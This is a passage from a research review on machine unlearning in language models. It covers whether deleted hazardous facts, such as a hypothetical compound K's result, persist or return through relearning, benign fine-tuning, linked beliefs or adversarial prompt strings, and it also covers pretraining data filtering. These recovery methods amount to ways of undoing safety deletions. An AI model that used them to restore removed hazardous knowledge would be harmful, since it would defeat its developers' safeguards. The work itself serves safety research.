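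Deletion also became less effective as the list of targets grew. With the minimum cut on Qwen, the average path score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. One likely reason is that the search misses paths. On Gemma, the search kept 1,376 paths, while a search through a reference graph built from the books kept 2,794. Without the names decoded from the middle layers, the Gemma search would have kept only 828. An engineer who queries a model for facts linked to K could miss many of them in the same way.

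The results also depended on how the engineer changed the weights. When Wang and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights in Qwen, deleting the targets alone gave three of the five methods negative path scores, the lowest being −0.64. The model's confidence in the surviving supporting paths had risen enough to outweigh the paths that the deletion broke or weakened. Adding the cut improved all five scores, although one remained slightly negative.

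For K, a minimum cut would spare very little. Removing one link is enough to break a chain of deductions, but K's relatives are separate pieces of evidence, and each reveals something about the result on its own. The cut would have to include all five, as well as the belief about the weak bond itself. It would also remove too much. A retrained reference gives each relative a probability of 0.26, whereas the cut would leave a gap, and someone who found five related compounds missing from an otherwise complete model of chemistry could guess why.

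### Whether a finding enters more widely than it leaves

If learning a finding changes many related beliefs and deleting it reverses only a few, some of those changes would remain after every deletion. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared editing with unlearning and reported an asymmetry of this kind. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, with broad concepts at the root and specific details at the leaves. They then updated facts at each level in 13 models, with 1 billion to 123 billion weights, and tested the models on related facts.

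They concluded that editing tends to over-spread, changing related facts it should have left alone, while unlearning tends to under-spread, leaving related facts as they were. In open-ended answers, they recorded over-spreading in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning, and incomplete forgetting in 20% after editing and 35% after unlearning.

However, the main measurements are too indirect to settle the matter. Luo and colleagues estimated both kinds of spread from accuracy on multi-step questions, counting low accuracy after editing as over-spreading and high accuracy after unlearning as under-spreading. A model that is bad at such questions would therefore seem to over-spread after an edit and to forget thoroughly after unlearning. In several of their comparisons, average accuracy on the updated facts was about 16% to 35%, while guessing on these four-choice questions would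 give 25%.

Luo and colleagues' unlearning method taught the model a replacement answer, such as 1955 instead of 1953 for the discovery of the DNA double helix, which makes it another form of editing. They write in the introduction that editing over-spreads most at higher levels of the hierarchy, but in the results section they write that it does so at lower levels. When they made five updates in a row, accuracy on the first fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% with editing, but from 54.2% to 27.2% with unlearning. They took this as a sign that unlearning disturbs connected knowledge more, which is hard to reconcile with under-spreading.

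Other evidence on how far forgetting spreads is also mixed. *RippleBench* (2025) measured Llama 3's accuracy on biology questions at increasing distances from the hazardous knowledge that several methods were meant to remove. Accuracy dropped near the target and mostly recovered further away. But it dropped much less on questions that covered the same topic in different words than on the exact test questions, so a deletion can appear successful on those test questions while leaving most of the surrounding knowledge in place.

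*PrivUn* (2026) found a different result for personal data. Deleting just 5% of the targeted records from a collection of Enron data also suppressed answers about associated records, at least under the simplest attack, which recovered less than 1% of either group. A stronger attack recovered much of both. The forgetting spread through shared internal representations rather than explicit relationships such as who knew whom. The high path scores on Qwen after deleting only the targets also suggest that forgetting can spread well beyond the facts the model is trained to forget.

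Learning and forgetting may therefore differ more in where they spread than in how far. Learning a finding could shift the beliefs it is evidence for, while deleting it could weaken whatever is stored in the same parts of the model. After the deletion, some compounds related to K would then keep their raised probabilities, and the model would become less accurate about some unrelated compounds.

A direct test would track the same beliefs as a model learns the finding and after the finding is deleted. If learning K's result raises a relative from 0.26 to 0.50 and deleting it lowers the relative to 0.44, deletion has reversed 0.06 of a 0.24 shift, or a quarter. Averaging this fraction over many linked beliefs, with unrelated beliefs as controls, would show how much of the finding's spread remained. Luo and colleagues did not measure this, because they applied editing and unlearning separately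 and never taught a model a finding in order to delete it.

### Well-connected facts

A dangerous finding may well connect to a lot of other chemistry, so it matters whether highly connected facts are harder to delete. In *The Curse of Popularity*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024) studied how deleting a fact damages other knowledge. They trained small models on two invented networks of facts about 200 entities. Connections were spread fairly evenly in one network, while a few hubs had a large share of them in the other, as in many real networks. They then deleted single facts by using ROME to replace the correct answer with a special "deleted" entity.

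In the network with hubs, the damage rose with the number of connections the fact's subject had, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. In the even network, the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.30. The largest loss in overall accuracy was about 1.1 percentage points, although the title calls the effect catastrophic for popular entities. ROME itself may explain much of the pattern. The same group later found that ROME's edits mainly damage other facts about the same subject, and there are more of those facts when the subject is a hub.

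Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether well-connected facts are more likely to leak after deletion. They built one graph from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. In each graph, a link joins two names that appear together in the text. Of the nine measures they tried, the one that best predicted recall scores a question x as

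DWIS(x, R) = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n, R).

The sum covers every entity n named in the question. Here freq(n) is the number of times n appears in the question, and hops(n, R) is the number of links between n and the nearest entity in R, a set of central entities. A question that names three people once each, at distances of 0, 1 and 2, scores 1 + 0.85 + 0.72 = 2.57.

Before unlearning, four models with between 2.7 billion and 13 billion weights answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After deletion with a version of Who's Harry Potter that trains the model to give generic replies, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing other answers, they were negative for all four models on both subjects, at −0.14 to −0.25.

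Shah and colleagues interpret this as a difference in depth. Training on generic replies covers up the old answer but leaves its connections intact, so well-connected facts remain the easiest to recall. Gradient ascent repeatedly changes weights that many of the unwanted facts share, and a well-connected fact depends on more of those weights. If they are right, having many connections would make K's result more likely to survive training on generic replies and less likely to survive gradient ascent. Gradient ascent also made invented answers more likely for the questions with the highest scores.

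These correlations are modest, since −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether the model answers correctly. The formula also scores the question rather than the stored fact, so naming more people raises the score even if the answer is the same. Shah and colleagues tested for a causal effect by rewriting low-scoring questions to name more people or things. Correct answers rose from 11% to 69% after the generic-reply method and fell from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. The rewriting changed what the models said, but extra names also work as hints, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of how a fact is connected inside the model.

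### Facts taught alongside their supports

The main difficulty in applying these experiments to K is that the target fact did not produce the facts that support it. Wu and colleagues trained their models on facts about Camila's child, her husband and Wyatt's father together. The models in the other two deep unlearning studies had probably read about Brookfield Place and the Weasley family in many separate texts.

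As with the chains from Harry Potter to Hogwarts, a reference model retrained on the other 699 facts in the dataset would hold the same supporting facts. Anyone who knew the rules could still use them to work out that Wyatt is Camila's child. By the tests used for K, that is independent rediscovery, and a superficial deletion that matched this reference would be clean. Deep unlearning is a stricter goal because it requires removing true information that never depended on the target. An operator worried about a dangerous finding may want that, but failing to achieve it does not show that the finding spread.

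A small change to the family dataset could provide the missing test. Researchers would teach a model that Camila's child is Wyatt and that her husband is Xavier, but never state who Wyatt's father is. They would train a reference model on the same facts, leaving out the target fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. If the first model named Xavier as Wyatt's father and the reference model did not, the target fact would have created that belief.

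Researchers could then delete the target and check whether the belief about Wyatt's father remained. If it did, the model would re-infer the target from that belief and the marriage. To rule out a residual trace of the target as the cause of recovery, they would reset the belief about the father to its reference value and see whether recovery stopped.

The first step might fail because the model might never form a belief about Wyatt's father. Models that learn plainly stated facts often can't combine them, as Dai and colleagues found with chained biomedical questions. Training on varied documents that use the facts as well as state them would make the belief more likely to form. If it still didn't form, it couldn't remain after the deletion, and any recovery of the target would need another explanation.

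## Relearning experiments: removed facts that return with further training

Relearning experiments test for traces of a deleted fact that further questioning of the altered model may not reveal. Researchers train the model further on data that leave out the fact, then ask about it again. If the fact comes back, the weights probably still held something, because the new data did not state it. Such a return is also a practical problem for the laboratory, which will go on training its model on new chemistry after deleting K's result.

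### The held-out test

Deeb and Roger designed a test of this kind to check whether the altered weights still carry information about the deleted answers, which their criterion rules out. An engineer deletes a large group of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and the tester splits them at random into two sets, T and V. The tester then retrains the altered model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help predict the year of another, so retraining on T doesn't teach the model the answers in V. But it can bring those answers back if the deletion only trained the model to answer such questions badly.

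They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They deleted the facts using plain sentences, but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. One deletion method combined gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text, and another trained the model on wrong answers. They also tried RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations when it reads unwanted text. The score was

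recovery rate = A(altered model) / A(original model),

where A is accuracy on V after retraining on T. In an invented case, if the original model scores 80% and the altered model 72%, the recovery rate is 90%.

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided that the deletion had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger deletion did little to prevent recovery. Retraining still brought back most of the years after RMU had been applied to them so heavily that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

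Deeb and Roger also checked the test on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it random birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then tried to delete some of them by adjusting only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one because, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, a deletion might hide each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on T would then do little to recover V. A laboratory that deletes a single finding also has no T to retrain on, but it could teach the model harmless invented results along with K's, delete them all together, and use the invented ones as T.

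### When the fact arrives late

K's result would reach the model after most of its training. The closest case in these experiments is a list of random names and birth years that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25%, so if the original model knew nearly all the birth years, these two methods left very little for retraining to recover.

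Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse. Another possible reason is that older facts have more support elsewhere in the model. A model that has lost the founding year of the World Health Organization may still contain the fact that the organization celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. Retraining on other years could make the model answer with a year again, and the right one could be worked out from the anniversary. A random birthday has no such support. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger would have needed a version of Llama 3 trained without the deleted facts, so some of the 88% may come from inferring the facts again rather than recovering them.

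The low rates are encouraging for K, but they come from one dataset and did not hold for RMU. The model might also learn K's result from varied reports and reviews, which would probably spread it further. A random birthday has no linked beliefs, so the test does not cover recovery of K through the beliefs linked to it.

### Recovery from harmless text

Deleted facts can also return when the new training text is harmless and does not contain the answer. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this benign relearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to delete facts about 10 invented authors from Phi-1.5, a small language model. Asked to continue a list of one author's books, the model then answered "Tensor Law" instead of the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan". They retrained it on some of the deleted questions, which covered a different book by the same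 author but never named "Le Petit Sultan". After this retraining, the model gave the correct title.

In another experiment, they deleted the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 and retrained the model on passages without any sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model named Hermione Granger again when asked which character campaigns for house-elves. In both experiments, more than 70% of answers contained the missing keyword after a light deletion. The keywords were harder to recover after a longer deletion, and longer retraining did not always bring back more of them.

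The book title is better evidence of a hidden trace than Hermione's name, because a model could hardly guess an invented title. It might produce Hermione's name, however, if it retained anything about the series and the passages had mentioned her friends.

Hu and colleagues then used lists of common first names to study when retraining on one part of a deleted text brings back another. They trained Llama 2 on lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then deleted those lists from the model. They retrained it on the same lists, each cut off after "Anthony". The model started to write "Mark" again, though the retraining never included it. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, it came back in 8% of tests after 7 retraining steps and in every test after 17. With three appearances, it came back in 23% of tests after 17 steps, and with one appearance it never did.

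This suggests that K's result would be more likely to return if it had appeared in many training documents than if it had appeared only once. However, the name lists contain no meaning to reason from, so the experiment measures only how strongly the model associates two words.

### Shared wording

Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that further training brings back a deleted fact more effectively when the new text is about the same topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that this comparison was flawed because the sets of text differed in size, so the model took more training steps on some than on others. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score at any step, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet") worked about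 as well as text about Harry Potter.

Yoon and colleagues suspected that wording mattered more. They measured the similarity of two sentences as

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length in characters. "K breaks down" and "J breaks down" differ in one character out of 13, so their similarity is 0.92.

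Researchers deleted facts about 10 invented authors from Llama 2, then tried to recover the authors' full names by retraining the model on one of two sets of questions. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the deleted questions. This similarly worded set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the deleted questions, compared with 0.23 for the set about the same authors, and it brought back more names with all three deletion methods. When the facts had been deleted with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors recovered no names, while the similarly worded questions brought names back after only a few updates.

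This happened partly because training on the similarly worded questions changed the weights in much the same direction as training on the deleted ones would have, the kind of overlap GradSim measures. Yoon and colleagues also found that deletion had raised the model's error more on the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" than on the names. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the names came back with it.

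Both sets of name questions also ask for the same kind of fact, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the kind of fact. A further experiment supports the role of wording. Before the deletion, Yoon and colleagues had a language model rephrase the unwanted questions in many ways without changing their meaning. Deletion then affected the names and the surrounding phrases about equally, and after 50 deletion steps, training on the similarly worded set no longer brought the names back. The edited model also kept more of its other knowledge, scoring an average of 0.31 instead of 0.16 on the remaining authors.

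A laboratory probably writes up all its sunlight tests in the same format. If it deletes K's report only in that format, routine training on reports about unconnected compounds might bring K's result back. Deleting the report in many different wordings should reduce that risk.

### Undoing the erasing step

Researchers can't easily see inside a language model while a fact is returning, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks whose weights a person can read directly. Each network learned a logical formula such as "variables 1 to 4 are all true, or variables 5 to 8 are all true". Each group of variables, called a clause, stands in for a piece of knowledge. The researchers erased one clause, retrained the network on examples of the other clauses, and checked whether it could again recognise at least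 80% of the erased clause's examples.

Two of the three methods, gradient ascent and task vectors, were also used in the family experiment on deep unlearning. The third, distillation, trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the erased clause. The table shows the results when no variable appeared in more than one clause. The distance is 0 if the weights that detect clauses still point in their original direction and 1 if they are at right angles to it.

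| Erasing method | Runs in which the clause returned within 60 epochs | Median epochs to return | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 37 | 0.000 |
| Task vector | 83% | 14 | 0.004 |
| Distillation | 0% | None returned | 1.013 |

The clause might have returned because the deletion was so slight that any small disturbance could undo it, or because retraining pushed the weights back the way they had come. Kodama and colleagues distinguished the two by comparing the weight change during retraining, d_f, with the change needed to restore the original weights, d₀. They calculated

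parallel fraction = ‖d_f∥‖ / ‖d_f‖,

where d_f∥ is the part of d_f that lies along the line of d₀, and the double bars measure length. Suppose restoring two weights would take a change of (3, 4). A retraining step of (0.6, 0.8) has a parallel fraction of 1, and a step of (0.8, −0.6) has a fraction of 0. For a clause of four variables, random movement would give about 0.42 on average.

After task vector deletions, retraining on unrelated clauses gave average fractions between 0.96 and 1.00, so the weights moved back along the path of the deletion. The fractions were about as high for clauses that the researchers hadn't tried to erase. Retraining therefore seems to reverse the deletion's overall effect on the network, and the missing clause returns as a by-product.

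The distilled network, the closest thing here to a retrained reference, never regained the erased clause when trained on unrelated clauses. But it also failed to regain the clause within 60 epochs when trained on all the data, including examples of that clause. When trained only on those examples, it regained the clause after a median of 17 epochs. Slow relearning can therefore mean that the information is gone or that the network is hard to change.

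### Distance from the original weights

An engineer might be able to use how far a deletion moved a model's weights to predict whether relearning will reverse it. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that this worked for image classifiers. They used many methods to delete particular training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%. Further training on only the remaining images raised it to nearly 100%, while a reference model retrained without the deleted images stayed at 50%.

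Two measures predicted how well an altered model resisted relearning. One is the L₂ distance from the original model, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If only two weights changed, by 3 and 4, the distance would be 5. The other is linear mode connectivity. The original and altered models are connected if the models on a straight line between their weights also perform well. An altered model that stays close to the original and connected to it can probably return to it easily with further training. Siddiqui and colleagues used these measures to design deletion methods that resisted relearning better than earlier ones.

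The distance between the new weights and the originals is only a rough guide to whether a removed fact will return. In the two-layer networks, gradient ascent left the weights slightly closer to the originals than task vectors did, yet the erased clause returned less often after gradient ascent. Weights can also move a long way without losing the information, because a network can represent the same knowledge with very different weights.

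### Why most of this is a residual trace

Most of these experiments used facts that would change hardly any of a model's other beliefs, such as an author's invented name or a random birthday. The model would have little to re-infer such a fact from, so a correct answer after retraining almost has to come from a trace of the fact itself. In the two-layer networks without shared variables, the remaining clauses contain no evidence about the erased one. Retraining often brought back exact details, such as a full name or a book title, that linked beliefs could not have supplied.

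High recovery rates are therefore evidence that deletion methods leave facts in the weights, but they give little indication of how often a finding returns through the beliefs it changed. A method could pass all these tests and still leave K's relatives at 0.5. All the language models here also had 8 billion weights or fewer, and a larger model might be better at inferring the finding from such beliefs.

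### Tests that teach the answer

Further training can also teach a model something new, which a tester may mistake for recovery. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before the authors were invented, so it could not have known about them. Training it on 100 to 500 of the questions still significantly raised its accuracy on the others. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model choose the right option.

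A tester can also add information through the prompt. Some evaluations search for a string of 100 tokens that brings back deleted answers when placed before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry at most roughly 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits. Choosing the right option on 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain all those answers. But a search that used fewer than ten questions seems unlikely to have encoded the answers to the rest.

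Feng and colleagues overtrained a copy of a small model on the test answers, then used seven of the questions to find a string for that copy. The same string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of that gain may reflect skill at multiple-choice questions instead of added knowledge. In another experiment, an altered model given a string was 53.9% accurate when it chose a letter, but only 26.3% accurate when it had to write out the answer.

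They recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test could add, and check several answer formats. For K, a laboratory should test for the half-life with an open-ended question as well as a four-option multiple-choice question.

The most direct way to answer the objection is to give the same further training to a model that never learned the fact, as Deeb and Roger did for the birthdays. That model reached at most 31.2%, so the retraining itself cannot explain the high recovery they found with RMU. The objection also fails for the image classifiers, because the retrained reference stayed at 50%. The experiments on book titles and authors' names used the same invented authors as the multiple-choice questions, but the model had to write the exact title or name, which is much harder to get right by noticing patterns.

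A very short prompt can also rule out teaching. Feng and colleagues recommend a measure of memorisation called the adversarial compression ratio,

ACR(y) = |y| / |x*|,

where |y| is the length of a text in tokens and |x*| is the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If a 6-token prompt makes the model reproduce a 30-token line from K's laboratory log, the ratio is 5, and the prompt is probably too short to have contained the line. A low ratio is inconclusive, because a model can know a fact without having memorised any sentence that states it.

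### A reference that also regains facts

If facts are isolated, a reference model that never saw the deleted fact should stay near its starting level at predicting it during further training. But scientific facts support one another, so further training may help even this model predict the deleted fact. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) measured this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and store a vector, or list of numbers, for each entity and each relation. In one version, TransE, a fact is rated plausible if the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector.

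The relearning experiments deleted 10% of the facts from each of two knowledge graphs. The smaller, FB15k-237, has about 272,000 training facts and 14,541 entities. The altered model was then trained further on remaining facts and on true facts that were new to it, but never on the deleted ones. A retrained reference model received the same further training.

To score a model, they had it rank possible answers and averaged one divided by the rank of the right answer. A right answer in first place scores 1, and one in fourth place scores 0.25. If M is the average score on the deleted facts, u is the altered model, g is the reference, and a prime marks a model after further training, then

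leakage = [M(u′) − M(u)] − [M(g′) − M(g)].

In an invented example, the altered model's score rises from 0.22 to 0.30 and the reference's from 0.21 to 0.26. Leakage is the difference between the two rises, 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. A tester without the reference would have counted the whole 0.08 as leakage.

The table gives the measured averages for TransE on FB15k-237. GraphDPO and ZeroFisher are earlier deletion methods, and Fazel and colleagues propose Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning (KAU). They tried 48 versions of the further training and report each method at the version and moment at which it leaked most, so the reference's rise differs from row to row.

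| Method | Rise in altered model | Rise in reference | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFisher | 0.0933 | 0.0192 | 0.0741 |
| GraphDPO | 0.0789 | 0.0351 | 0.0437 |
| KAU | 0.0634 | 0.0419 | 0.0215 |

About two thirds of the rise with KAU also occurred in the reference, compared with about a fifth with ZeroFisher. Because references vary, Fazel and colleagues trained two more for each type of embedding on this graph. KAU still leaked 44% to 67% less than GraphDPO with every reference.

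Almost all of the recovery came through changes in the vectors of the entities in the deleted facts. Fazel and colleagues copied only those vectors from the model after further training into the model before it. This reproduced 95% to 105% of the full rise, for both the reference and the altered models. Copying only the relations' vectors reproduced less than 10%.

Suppose such an embedding held the fact that K breaks down in sunlight. An engineer might delete it by moving K's vector away from the vector for sunlight. That also damages other facts that use the same vectors, such as what K dissolves in or which other compounds break down in sunlight. Further training repairs those facts by moving the vectors back, which makes the deleted fact plausible again. Retraining reversed the erasing step in the two-layer networks in much the same way.

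KAU tries to predict this repair and make changes that will survive it. In a simplified version of the mathematics, the fraction of a change that survives in a given direction is

σ / (λ + σ),

where λ measures how strongly the new training facts depend on that direction, and σ is larger when further training is shorter. With σ set to 1, a tenth of the change survives where λ is 9, and 80% survives where λ is 0.25. KAU therefore favours directions with a small λ. It also tries to leave the remaining facts' scores unchanged so that further training has less to repair.

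Across three types of embedding, KAU reduced leakage relative to GraphDPO, the better of the earlier methods, by 46% to 63% on FB15k-237 and by 50% to 82% on the larger graph, CoDEx-L. It also kept more of the remaining facts. Its predictions of which individual facts would return correlated only weakly with which ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.21 in the most closely examined run. Methods based on weight distance and mode connectivity also reduced leakage, but by less than KAU. A method that distorted the weights did not reduce it.

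Fazel and colleagues describe the reference as re-inferring the deleted facts, which is independent rediscovery in the terms used for K. Leakage excludes that part of the recovery, but the rest could come from a residual trace, re-inference from beliefs that the deleted facts had changed, or both. The hybrid models cannot separate these two sources because an entity's vector holds everything the model has learned about it.

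Linked beliefs can produce leakage on their own, as the earlier figures for K show. Suppose the laboratory has removed every trace of K's measurement but left the probability of the weak bond at 0.5. The altered model then gives K a 0.50 chance of breaking down, compared with 0.18 in the reference model. When both models learn that one of K's relatives has broken down, the altered model's probability for K rises to 0.74 and the reference model's to 0.35. The leakage formula gives an excess rise of 0.24 − 0.17 = 0.07.

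The formula also leaves out the gap of 0.32 from before the new training, so the laboratory would have to report it separately, as Fazel and colleagues do. To look for a residual trace, the laboratory could train both models on sunlight reports in the same format about compounds that have no bearing on the weak bond. An ideal reasoner would not change its estimate for K after reading them. If the altered model still raised its estimate more than the reference model did and began to give K's half-life correctly, a residual trace would be the likely cause.

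## Models that never saw the finding: how much they can infer or rediscover

Deletion can at best make a model match a reference model retrained without the finding. Even then, the altered model can work out anything the reference can.

For compound K, that limit depends on the rest of the data. A model that never saw K's result gives K a probability of 0.18, or 0.35 if one related compound has broken down in an independent test. This rises to 0.61 with two such results and 0.80 with three. If journals have published all three, even perfectly deleting K's own result leaves the model at 0.80.

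To study this limit, some researchers keep a whole subject out of the training data and measure how much of that subject the model still lacks. Others scatter hints about a fact through the data and test whether the model infers it.

### Keeping a subject out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Their filter first searched each document for key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The rest went to a small classifier, which selected the ones to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

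The stronger filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

The researchers tested the models on four-option biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

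The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after their original training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores. In the relearning experiments, harmless text often revived deleted facts. It probably didn't do so here because the filtered models had never learned the facts and so had no trace of them.

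The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it, and did well on 1,000 new questions when given a paper's abstract containing the answer. Training on false documents about the subject did not improve on filtering, and often raised the models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biology, which helped them guess.

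They also suggest why filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no specific knowledge to be rude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

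Removing the record of a single result like K's leaves the rest of chemistry available as evidence for it, and removing every document that bears on it would discard far more useful data than hiding the result justifies. Filters are also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it flagged was unwanted, and it discarded over 8% of the training data.

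### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter wastes less text if it removes only the relevant words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closest subject to keep. Their classifier marked individual medical tokens. In the stricter of two versions, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

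The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little accuracy in biology. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

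Rathi and Radford also applied RMU, one of the deletion methods from the relearning experiments, to an ordinary model. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to return to normal as the RMU model did.

Their classifier looks for tokens about medicine, which are not always the ones that improve a model's medical ability. They recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short phrases in English documents, which a filter for French documents would have missed. The classifier for K's result would also miss relevant text, because a paper on a related compound can raise K's probability without mentioning K.

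### Suppression during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combines filtering with training the model against the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. Glarou and Jaggi discarded the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the discarded text.

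They then trained each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table compares models with about 1 billion weights. The last two columns show how much each method increased prediction error, compared with no filtering, on ordinary text and on the answers to biology questions.

| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering | Error on ordinary text | Error on biology answers |
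|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0× | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4× | +0.01 | +0.59 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size. At 113 million weights, the suppressed model needed about 3 times as many tokens as the document-filtered one, and here it needed 20 times as many. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the medical training past this point, the token-filtered model improved as little on medical questions as the suppressed one.

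These budgets are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of papers. A model can probably learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers well before it learns many of the facts in them. The models also differed in size and subject, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much training it generally takes to undo a filter.

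Suppression also has a different aim from clean deletion, because it pushes a model below the level of one that never saw the material. A suppressed K might therefore stand out among related beliefs, just as a falsely stable K would.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a fact from training documents that each contain only a small part of the evidence. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out-of-context" means that the evidence appears only in training, not in the prompt.

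In their main experiment, the researchers gave five cities, including Paris, code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place. They used only known places at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't identify the hidden city from a nearby one, and added noise to the distances. No document contained the hidden city's name or any other information about it.

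The models correctly identified the city behind the code name 56% of the time on average. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. To answer the food question, a model had to connect the code name with a country and then use what it had already learned about that country.

The other four tasks used hidden facts of different kinds.

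| Task | Each training example | Hidden fact | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One or more flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities separated a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin in 22 of 24 cases |
| Functions | An input and output of a function with a random name | The function's rule | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions, but trouble with more complex ones |
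| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the correct values |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The function task also tested whether models could use what they had inferred. They could often invert a function, but scored only 6% above the baseline at combining two functions.

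When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. They did not let it write out any reasoning, so a model that reasons step by step might do much better. The result still suggests that the fine-tuned models had inferred the hidden facts during training, since GPT-3.5 could not work them out from the prompt.

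In a 2024 study by Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. But results varied between training runs and with the wording of the questions, especially on the harder tasks. The training sets were also unusually favourable to inference, with thousands of examples about a few hidden facts and little else. The researchers concluded that models were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that a dangerous case would require.

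### Why scattered evidence can be enough

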